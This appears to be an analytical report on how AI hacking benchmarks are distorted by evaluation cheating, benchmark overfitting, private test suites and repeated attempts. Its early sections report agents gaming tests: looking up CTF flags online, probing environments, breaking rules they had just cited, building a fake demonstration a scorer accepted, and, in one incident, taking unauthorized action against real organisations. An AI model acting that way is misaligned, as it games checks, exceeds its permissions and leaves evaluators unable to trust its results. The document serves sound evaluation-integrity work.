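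Broken tasks can raise a score instead of lowering it, so testers should check that every task works before they worry about the agent's behavior. In one of the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target on Cybench, so it found the organizers' write-up and took the flag from there. In another, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it was supposed to analyze, called the task "well-known", and produced the flag anyway. Stein and colleagues describe an agent on BountyBench, another hacking benchmark, that lacked the software it needed and built a fake demonstration that the scorer accepted. AISI's most extreme case also came from a task that a set-up error had made impossible. The agent tried so persistently to reach AISI's own systems that it set off a security alert.

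### What happened when Dreadnode let agents search

The highest published estimate comes from Dreadnode, a company that builds AI tools for security testing. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models from seven companies on the 23 medium-difficulty tasks in Cybench. The agents could run commands and code, search the web and open web pages. Each had 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per task.

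Every model attempted every task once under each of three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution online or in the environment's files. The third listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the right flag.

That produced 22 × 23 × 3 = 1,518 transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each one. The researchers had noticed that the model overlooked things in transcripts of more than 100 messages (the average transcript had about 111), so they also used a simple program to search for patterns it might have missed. The model then reconsidered any case where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained unresolved. The researchers excluded 23 transcripts because Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without doing anything under the second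 set of instructions.

With no instruction about cheating, there were 22 × 23 = 506 attempts, and 210 of them passed. The audit found signs of cheating in 78 of the passes:

pass rate = 210 ÷ 506 = 41.5 percent

share of passes with cheating = 78 ÷ 210 = 37.1 percent

clean solve rate = (210 − 78) ÷ 506 = 132 ÷ 506 = 26.1 percent

All the models tried to cheat at least once except an older DeepSeek model, which didn't solve anything. Of the 167 attempts with any sign of cheating, 161 involved searching the web.

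| | No instruction | Plain instruction | Warning of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Passes with signs of cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Clean solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts with any cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Attempts using the web to cheat | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts probing the environment | 15 | 29 | 20 |

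The agents could probably solve more than 26.1 percent of the tasks unaided, because an agent that looks up a solution may have been able to find it without help. With no instruction against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, only 8 of them cleanly. With the plain instruction, it passed 20, all cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. But GPT-5.4 solved 9 tasks cleanly once it had been told not to cheat, so its original score of 10 was close to what it could achieve without cheating.

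The clean solve rates under the other two sets of instructions, 36.0 and 34.4 percent, are better estimates of what the agents could do without cheating. By that measure, cheating raised the average score by 6 or 7 points, rather than 15. (Neither figure excludes memorized solutions.)

The count of cheated passes may also be too high. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if it contained any sign of cheating, including a search for the competition's name, whether or not the agent found anything useful. Some of the 78 agents probably searched, found nothing useful and then solved the task themselves.

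The instructions clearly reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Even with the warning of automatic failure, eight models got at least one pass by cheating. Seven models that had never probed the environment began doing so under the warning. In seven cases, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning just before breaking it.

Results for single models are less reliable because each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions. Even when no cheating was involved, a task's result changed between instructions 18.9 percent of the time, so the researchers advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of four tasks or fewer.

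### Why the estimates range from 0.3 to 37 percent

The results of the Cybench audits appear to differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because the audits used different numerators and denominators to calculate their rates.

| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successes due to cheating | All Cybench transcripts | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | Successes with cheating | Successful Cybench runs | 3.4% |
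| Kouremetis and colleagues | Successes with any sign of cheating | Successful runs, no instruction | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Successes with any sign of cheating | All runs, no instruction | 15.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | All runs with any sign of cheating | All runs, no instruction | 33.0% |

The denominator of CAISI's rate is all transcripts, including failures. Calculated that way, Dreadnode's rate is 78 ÷ 506, or 15.4 percent. That is still about 50 times CAISI's rate, so the denominator explains only a small part of the difference.

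The choice of models explains more of the difference between CAISI's and Dreadnode's results. CAISI's average included many older models that never found a solution online, while Dreadnode tested mostly models from 2026. If GPT-5 had attempted each of the 40 tasks three times, its three successful lookups would be 2.5 percent of its attempts.

Internet access is probably the largest factor. Dreadnode gave its agents a search tool, while CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general-purpose coding tools. Milner and colleagues used strong 2026 models in an ordinary hacking scaffold and found 8 lookups among 1,056 flags. In the CTFusion study described earlier, adding a search tool nearly doubled an agent's score on old tasks.

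The definitions differ too. CAISI counted a case only if the cheating led directly to the solution, while Dreadnode counted any successful run that showed a sign of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues say they also counted failed attempts, but this can't explain the 37.1 percent, which covers only successes.

Another explanation they offer is that earlier tests may have used instructions that already discouraged cheating. This doesn't fit CAISI's Cybench runs, because CAISI found that its instructions for them had not forbidden looking up flags or walkthroughs.

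A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle most of this: run the same models on the same tasks with and without a search tool, then apply both CAISI's and Dreadnode's definitions to the transcripts. Until then, there is no basis for treating any of these percentages as a property of Cybench itself, or for subtracting 37 percent from another tester's score.

### Closing the gaps, and what it costs

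The most direct way to prevent leakage is to run the test offline. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the center is doing this for coding tests but not for hacking tests, where agents had good reasons to go online, such as installing software, reading documentation and using a public database of factored numbers for cryptography tasks. If agents lost that access, a tester might underestimate what they could do in a real attack.

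CAISI's compromise for hacking tests is an allowlist, which blocks everything except software installation and certain named sites. *Sandbox network isolation*, part of the software documentation of the AI testing group METR, requires strict isolation for cyber tests, with any exceptions listed by name. The Kimi K3 case shows the weakness of allowlists, since a site may host both the software an agent needs and the answers it shouldn't see. A tester could avoid this by copying the necessary software to a private server in advance, but that takes more preparation and might leave out something that a good solution needs.

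Even with the internet blocked, a model can find answers inside the environment, so testers also have to remove leftover solution files, flags in configuration files and project histories that contain the later fix. They have to be careful, because deleting a file that the task needs makes the task impossible, and judging from the earlier examples, an impossible task can also encourage shortcuts.

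To guard against grader gaming, the scorer has to check more than the final effect. CVE-Bench's second version closed several loopholes, and coding benchmarks can add tests that the agent never sees. However, a strict scorer may reject a legitimate solution that its designers didn't anticipate. ExploitGym's rule that the agent must use the specified flaw has this effect.

Clear rules are the easiest remedy, and Dreadnode's results suggest that they work fairly well, but they need to be precise. CAISI's old CVE-Bench instructions forbade any additional information about the flaw, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code and study it. The new rules allow this but forbid looking up analyses or exploit code for the flaw. They also state that causing the required effect without using the specified flaw counts as a failure. CAISI found that clearer rules also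 reduced false alarms in its transcript reviews.

Clear rules can also make comparisons fairer. If one model treats an unclear rule as permission and another treats it as a prohibition, the more cautious model may score lower even if it is just as good at hacking.

The tester still has to decide what to do with an attempt that breaks the rules. CAISI suggests discarding such attempts if they are rare and marking them as failures if they are common. The choice can change the score a lot. In Dreadnode's runs without instructions, treating cheated passes as failures gives 26.1 percent. Discarding all 167 attempts with signs of cheating gives

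132 ÷ (506 − 167) = 132 ÷ 339 = 38.9 percent

This second figure is probably too high if agents tended to cheat on the tasks they found hardest, because discarding those attempts leaves an easier set. Repeating the affected attempts with clear rules and no access to the answers would be better than either method, though it costs more.

Outsiders can check any of this only if they can see the transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the published safety reports of the companies in their study. Four companies reported on hacking ability, and none said it had audited those results for cheating. Publishing every transcript would help, but it would also reveal the solutions. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

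### When looking things up is a legitimate skill

Human hackers look things up all the time. An agent that finds the right page of a manual, or recognizes that a published technique fits a new target, is doing something useful. Neither Kouremetis and colleagues nor CAISI counted research into general techniques as cheating.

CAISI asks whether information a model finds during a test would also be available in the real setting the test imitates. An attacker there would have access to a manual for the target's software but not to the equivalent of a write-up of the exact puzzle, because no one publishes instructions for breaking into a particular company before someone has done it.

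Published exploits are a less clear case, because whether the agent should be allowed to use them depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that an agent could break into a company that hasn't installed last month's updates, the agent should be free to search for an existing exploit, as a real attacker would. The same search would give away the answer if the claim is that the agent can build an exploit for a flaw nobody has exploited before.

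Using the database of factored numbers is a borderline case. CAISI counts it as a legitimate resource, and an attacker could use it too. But the database might contain the number from an old CTF task only because an earlier competitor submitted it while solving that task. An agent that looks it up would then be using a small part of someone else's solution without knowing it.

A tester who cares about an agent's ability both with and without the web can run the test each way and report both scores. The difference shows how much the agent gains from public information, provided someone has checked the transcripts for copied answers.

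Open access also creates a risk of harm outside the test. AISI tests some agents with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what an attacker could do with them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, during a routine cyber test in July 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Reviewing transcripts after the run would have been too late to prevent this, so agents with open access need monitoring during the test.

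## Tuning to the benchmark and how private tests expose it

Benchmark overfitting can raise a model's score even if the model never saw an answer in training or during the test. Every benchmark rewards some habits that don't matter elsewhere, such as looking where CTF organizers tend to hide things.

### How overfitting happens without leaked answers

The most direct way to tune a model to a benchmark is to train it on tasks in the same format. The model then learns useful techniques as well as habits that only work in that format, and both raise its score.

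Developers can also overfit simply by choosing. They save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and try out many prompts and scaffolds. If they keep whichever scores highest on the benchmark, they are partly keeping the luckiest. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and each has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 40 tasks. Their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

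√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 7.9 points

The best of 20 will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the developer can expect to report about 65 percent. On fresh tasks, the same checkpoint would go back to about 50. With the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, choosing the best of 20 would add only 2.4 points. (Real models solve some tasks every time and others never, which makes the effect smaller in both cases.)

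A company can also make its model look better than it is by running ten benchmarks and reporting only the best six. The choice of scaffold can mislead readers in the same way. On its *Kimi K3* page, the Chinese company Moonshot AI lists the model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE using Moonshot's own scaffold, next to rivals' scores that mostly come from the official leaderboard. To its credit, Moonshot also gives Kimi K3's score with the leaderboard's scaffold, which is 67.3.

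Finally, a developer can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The new model may then do well on the kinds of tasks those outputs covered but much worse on others.

### What CTF-Dojo trained

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* describes training agents on 658 CTF tasks from an archive run by Arizona State University. The 658 exclude three tasks that also appeared in the benchmarks the researchers planned to use. A language model wrote the files needed to run each task in its own container.

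Two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the tasks, with up to 40 turns per attempt. To get more successes, the researchers gave the models write-ups for the 150 tasks that had them, with the flags blacked out, and later deleted the write-ups from the transcripts. They kept at most two successful attempts per task, which left 486 attempts on 274 tasks. They then trained three smaller Qwen3 models to imitate these attempts. The table shows the results for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

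| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 60.0% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All three | 323 | 20.3% | 31.9% |

The model improved on tasks it hadn't trained on, so it learned something more general than 274 solutions. But more than half of the extra solves came from InterCode-CTF, which consists of high-school tasks. All three benchmarks are also in the CTF format, and training and testing used the same scaffold and 40-turn limit. Some of the gain could come from learning to use that scaffold's tools within 40 turns.

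The researchers also varied the tasks' port numbers, file paths and flags between attempts, and they credit this with preventing overfitting. Their evidence is that Qwen3-Coder, the teacher model, solved 211 tasks in four tries with the variations and 169 without. But this measures how many tasks the teacher could solve, not whether the trained model overfitted. The variations also sometimes fixed containers that the language model had set up wrongly, which alone would raise the count.

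Practice of this kind produces real skill if the gains carry over to tasks from other sources, in other formats and with other scaffolds. But it can make a particular test unreliable, as with the Hack The Box write-ups. CAISI's CTF-Archive benchmark uses 285 tasks that seem to come from the same university archive, so a model trained on CTF-Dojo may have practiced on some of them.

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a larger case. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. In the company's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it came first on CyberGym, which requires reproducing known flaws, with 84.5 percent. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4 percent, well behind Claude Mythos 5 at 78.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5.

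First place on CyberGym means little here, because those two models were less than one point behind. The gap on ExploitBench suggests that GLM-5.3's skill is narrower than its CyberGym score implies. But GLM-5.3 still improved on its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which scored only 24.4 percent on ExploitBench, so the training must have helped with more than CyberGym. It is harder to tell whether skill at finding flaws carried over to exploiting them, since Z.ai may have rewarded exploits directly in training.

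### Comparing public and held-out scores

If a model does well on public benchmarks and much worse on a comparable held-out (private) suite, overfitting and contamination are the main suspects.

In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) compared two sets of results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but only about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old, on CAISI's suite. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it couldn't pick benchmarks that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

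Results on two software engineering benchmarks, the public SWE-bench Verified and the private PortBench, show how much the choice of comparison model matters. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another language.

| | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and 16 on the private one, which looks like overfitting. But it is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini on both, so either DeepSeek isn't unusually overfitted or GPT-5.4 mini has the same problem. The gap with Opus 4.6 may also be wider because PortBench requires skills that Opus 4.6 is better at. A private test differs from a public one in more than secrecy, so the two need to be as alike as possible in everything else.

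CAISI's comparison provides less evidence about hacking, because its only cyber benchmark was a difficult subset of CTF-Archive, which CAISI doesn't count among its held-out tests. DeepSeek's 32 percent score on that subset is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest statistically.

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) describes a private hacking test built from ten flaws that Lebovic's group found and never published, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. The large Qwen 3.5 model scored well on public benchmarks but very badly on this test. GLM 5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, on both public benchmarks and the private test. Ten scenarios are too few for a reliable ranking, but GLM 5.1's result is a reason not to assume that every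 cheap model with high public scores will fail private tests.

### Changing the format or the scaffold

Testers without a private suite can change the test format and see which scores stay high. *CAIBench*, a collection of benchmarks, lets them do this by testing the same models on security questions, CTF tasks, cyber ranges, and contests in which AI teams attack each other's machines while defending their own. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report that models scored around 70 to 89 percent on the questions but succeeded only 20 to 40 percent of the time in the attack and defense contests.

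Those percentages aren't really comparable, because the attack and defense figures are shares of matches won against other AI teams. GPT-5 won 40 percent of its matches, tied 40 percent and lost 20 percent. When nearly half of all matches end in a tie, teams playing each other win less than a third of their matches on average, however skilled they are.

The results on Cybench show more convincingly that a high knowledge score is poor evidence of hacking ability. Qwen3-32B scored 88 percent and GPT-5 scored 87 percent on CyberMetric, a set of multiple-choice security questions, but Qwen3-32B solved 10 percent of the tasks on Cybench and GPT-5 solved 28 percent. This difference doesn't prove that anyone tuned a model to the questions, since knowing about security and breaking into a machine are different skills.

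Testing models in a neutral scaffold can reveal a different kind of tuning. If a model's lead disappears there, the lead came from the developer's prompts and tools. The advantage may still be real, because an attacker could use the same scaffold. The tester should also check whether that scaffold helps on new tasks.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that a good match between model and scaffold can change results in attack and defense by a factor of up to 2.6. Their comparison of complete agents can't isolate the scaffold's effect, because each agent ran its own model. The matches also lasted 20 minutes and used two very easy machines. The experiment by Peng and colleagues described earlier shows the scaffold's effect more clearly, because it ran 13 scaffolds with the same model.

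### Predicting one score from the others

A tester can also use a model's other results to predict its score on a benchmark, and then check whether the actual score is suspiciously high. CAISI's reports use a statistical method that can be adapted for this. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to measure students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is

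p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50 percent chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The predicted score on a benchmark is the average of p over its tasks, and the excess is

E = actual score − predicted score

Suppose a model's results on other benchmarks give it an ability of 1. The suspect benchmark has 20 tasks with difficulty 0 and 20 with difficulty 2. The model should solve about 73 percent of the easier tasks and 27 percent of the harder ones, for a predicted score of 50 percent. If it solves 30 of the 40, it scores 75 percent, 25 points above the prediction. Chance would typically move the score by about 7 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

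The tester has to leave the suspected benchmark out when estimating the model's ability, or an inflated score will raise the prediction it is checked against. The tester should also estimate task difficulty from models that aren't under suspicion. If every developer has tuned to the same benchmark, its tasks will look easy and no model will stand out.

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which CAISI's own results call into question. Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, 57.2 percent to 40.7, but trailed it on the difficult CTF-Archive tasks, 65.6 percent to 70.5. If one number were enough, the same model should lead on both benchmarks, apart from chance. The most likely explanation is that the two models have different strengths, so an excess is a reason to look for tuning but doesn't prove it.

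### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model that later downloaded a benchmark's solutions, on July 16, 2026. Its general scores were close to those of the best US models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 came second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work done by agents.

A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker hacking results. The table adds more exact scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

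| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, full completions | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

The institutes ran only a few of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They also published an estimate of the model's overall hacking ability, but they based it on ExploitBench alone. The estimate is therefore the ExploitBench score converted to a different scale, so nobody can use it to check whether that score was surprising.

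Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's rival Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that some brittleness in Kimi K3 "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", meaning that Moonshot may have tuned it to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. The hacking results fit this idea but don't strongly support it. The usual sign of overfitting is that a model does well on public tests and badly on private ones of the same skill, but ExploitBench is public. Kimi K3's general scores were a poor guide to its exploit-building, which would be true even if those scores accurately measured its general ability.

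The Decoder suggests distillation instead. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so Claude's outputs would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. A model trained on them could match Claude at office work and still be unable to attack a browser. This would explain the zero on arbitrary code execution, but the same pattern would appear if Moonshot hadn't used another model's outputs and had done little training on exploits. GLM-5.3's 30-point improvement on ExploitBench came entirely from further training of GLM-5.2, so scores on this benchmark seem to depend heavily on what the developer trains for.

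Held-out tests of coding and office work could help separate these explanations. If Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks, the model's scores should fall on those tests too. If the model only lacked hacking data, its scores on them should not fall.

The institutes may also not have gotten the best out of Kimi K3. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study of other models, warned that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because UK AISI hadn't tried to find the best prompts and settings for each one. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on math, leaving out a prompt recommended by Z.ai lowered the scores by 5 to 10 percent. An effect of that size could narrow Kimi K3's gap on ExploitBench, but it would take a much larger one to get from 0 exploits to 20.

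The token limit is a more plausible explanation for the results on The Last Ones, where each attempt ended after 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 completed the range once within the limit, so it was capable of every step. If it was still making progress when its other attempts ran out of tokens, a higher limit would have raised its average. This explanation works less well for ExploitBench, because CAISI's earlier test of GLM-5.2 on that benchmark had a limit of 300 messages instead of a token limit. If Kimi K3 had the same limit, writing longer messages wouldn't have made it reach the limit any sooner.

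### Irregular's results

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, was more positive in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which reports results on three of its own test suites. Kimi K3 did well on Atomic Tasks, which test separate technical skills, and solved challenges involving browser exploitation and memory corruption. It was also the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, which tests multi-stage attacks. It made progress on FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real targets, but solved none of the challenges.

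These results count against the idea that Kimi K3 was good only at popular benchmarks. They also make it less likely that the model had no exploit training at all. However, browser exploitation varies widely in difficulty, and the ExploitBench flaws may be much harder than Irregular's.

The two assessments disagree less than their tone suggests. Both put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and behind the best US models. Irregular thinks it mainly lacked the reliability and efficiency to keep a long attack going, which fits with Kimi K3 completing The Last Ones only once. The evidence favors the fairly ordinary explanation that Kimi K3 had solid general hacking skills, little practice at advanced exploits and poor reliability over long attacks.

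### How far open-weight models lag

Converting scores into months behind the leading models makes it easier to compare tests that use different scales. A tester finds the earliest leading model that did about as well as the one being tested and counts the months between their releases. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind on its developer's benchmarks but eight months behind on someone else's, and a difference like that needs explaining.

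UK AISI tested hacking with its cyber ranges and with 70 narrow tasks, which allowed five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did as well on the narrow tasks as models released four months earlier, but on The Last Ones, one of the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

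Other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. CAISI put its hacking ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed it in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and two other models but found it less reliable. Agreement between testers who mostly use different tasks is better evidence than any one of their scores, because a developer would have to tune to all of the tests to produce it.

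Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up with Claude Mythos 5, a US model from June 2026. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges and concludes that the lag has "broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for Mythos 5. It also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 never did, and neither model finished the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, only three months after Kimi K3, so Moonshot could quickly fix whatever had held the earlier model back.

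### The limits of private suites

Outsiders can't check a private test. Earlier audits found broken tasks and faulty scorers in public benchmarks because anyone could inspect them, and private suites presumably contain similar mistakes that fewer people see. Irregular's article on Kimi K3 doesn't report how many tasks the model solved in Atomic Tasks, so readers have to take the word "strong" on trust. Trust matters even more when a US government body reports that US models are ahead. CAISI's use of public benchmarks alongside private ones helps, because a skeptic in another country can rerun ExploitBench.

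Private tests also become less private with use. A developer who gets a score for each of 20 checkpoints can pick the best one without seeing a single task, and luck then inflates the winning score by as much as in the earlier calculation. Even a general description of a test can help a developer prepare for it. UK AISI has published the size and layout of The Last Ones, which is enough for a developer to build practice networks of roughly the same kind.

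Running a test can expose its tasks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai never received the tasks, but it had to send the tasks to cloud services to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Unless the service deletes them, a copy remains outside the tester's control. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek used one set of puzzles that its owners call "semi-private" because other companies may already have seen them.

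Evaluators may have their own interests too. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which makes two of the models they tested and wrote the attack-and-defense challenges. Irregular does testing for AI companies that compete with Moonshot, which might make it harsher on Kimi K3, although a security company could also benefit from news that freely available models are becoming dangerous. Government institutes also depend on developers. UK AISI and CAISI needed the companies' cooperation to test US models with some safeguards switched off, and an institute might worry about losing that access if it publishes embarrassing results.

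Testers can reduce these problems by replacing tasks regularly and publishing the old ones, so that others can check their quality. They can also limit how many scores each developer receives, or let a second evaluator with different clients run the same suite.

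## How computation and repeated attempts change a score

A private test suite can't correct for unequal budgets. A model that gets ten times as many tokens as another, or ten attempts instead of one, can score higher even on tasks that no developer has seen.

### Training compute and test-time compute

Training compute goes into making a model, which keeps the resulting ability wherever it runs. The model uses test-time compute while it works on a task. This raises its chance of success on that one task but doesn't change the model.

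Training compute and test-time compute can partly replace each other. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much test-time compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). This substitution has limits, since in MIRI's data every generation of models stopped improving after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget.

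Testers can give a model more test-time compute by letting it reason for longer before each action, raising its token budget so that it can take more actions, running the task again from scratch, or setting several agents to work at once. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls compute serial when the tokens go into one long attempt and parallel when they go into several shorter ones. A long attempt gives the agent time to notice and fix its mistakes, and a new attempt lets it start over if it began badly.

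An agent also needs a scaffold that lets it use a large token budget, because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. McFadyen and colleagues replaced the earlier part of an attempt with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. Without something like this, an agent with a budget of 50 million tokens might reach the model's text limit with most of the budget unused.

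### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p and fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time, 16 attempts give

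1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56 percent

The model is no better at hacking than before. The tester has only changed what counts as solving the task.

In practice, nobody knows p. A tester runs n attempts and counts c successes. Putting c/n into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, so testers normally use a different estimate. They ask how often they would have seen a success if they had kept only k of the n attempts, chosen at random. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only failures, so

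pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts, so its pass@1 is 30 percent. Its pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71 percent, and its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent. From k = 8 upwards the estimate is 100 percent, because only seven attempts failed and any eight of the ten must include a success. Eight new attempts could still all fail, and would do so about 6 percent of the time if the true chance of success per attempt is 30 percent.

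### Why real attempts aren't independent

The benefit of extra attempts depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks, as with Astra's scores on the new V8 flaws. A model that has failed a task ten times probably can't do it, so an eleventh attempt is less likely to succeed than the model's average score suggests. If a model averages 5 percent because it always solves the same 5 tasks in 100 and never the rest, it will still solve only 5 after 16 attempts at each. It would be expected to solve about 56 if every task had a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt. Testers should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because applying the formula to the average score exaggerates the gain.

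ExploitBench shows how much a model's chance of success can vary between flaws. Mythos Preview had three runs at each of 41 flaws and fully exploited 18 of them at least once. If all 41 were equally hard, that result would imply a chance of about 18 percent per run, and roughly four-fifths of the 18 would have been exploited in only one run. Lee and Brumley report a median of two successful runs out of three for the 18, so the successes were concentrated on flaws that the model could exploit fairly reliably.

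Attempts can also influence each other. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model building on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. If a tester doesn't reset the environment, a second attempt may start with part of the work already done. Parallel agents that share their discoveries are dependent by design, so it makes more sense to count the group as one attempt that uses a lot of compute.

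### Who checks the answers

pass@k gives credit if any attempt succeeds, which is only useful if someone can tell which attempt that was. With a CTF task this costs almost nothing, because a program can check the flag. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, too. Sixteen tries therefore cost sixteen times the tokens but little or no extra human work.

Repeated attempts take much more human work when the model produces bug reports. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one real flaw of low severity and raised four false alarms, which they considered a low number, according to Epoch AI. If each report took two hours to check, confirming the one real flaw would still have taken ten hours. Running the model again might find more flaws, but someone would have to check those reports too, and the share of false alarms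 would probably rise once the easier flaws had run out. A model that can build exploits saves some of this work, because a working exploit is good evidence that the flaw is real.

Knowing whether an answer is right also helps the model during an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Agents in AISI's hacking tests are also told when they have succeeded, which seems fair for tasks where a real attacker would know.

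*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker may have only one chance to use an exploit, so its reliability matters. Someone attacking a browser can practice on their own copy, where failures only use up tokens. Practicing on a particular company's network is much harder, and a failed attempt there might alert the defenders. For that kind of target, the success rate of a single attempt is more relevant than pass@16.

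### Plotting success against tokens and dollars

A score is most useful when reported as a curve of success rate against token budget. The tester runs each attempt up to a high token limit and records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point, so one set of long runs covers every budget below the limit. The tester can then compare two models at equal budgets and see whether one leads at every budget or only at larger ones.

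The curve also shows whether the limit was high enough. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply it is still rising at the end:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 60 to 63 percent between 25 and 50 million tokens, g is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points. The researchers treat a g below 1 point as a sign of a plateau. On AISI's 71 CTF tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens, so none of the scores was the highest that model could reach.

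Models can plateau at very different points in a task. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because it was stuck at an early stage, while the newer of two versions of Mythos Preview leveled off after completing most of the steps.

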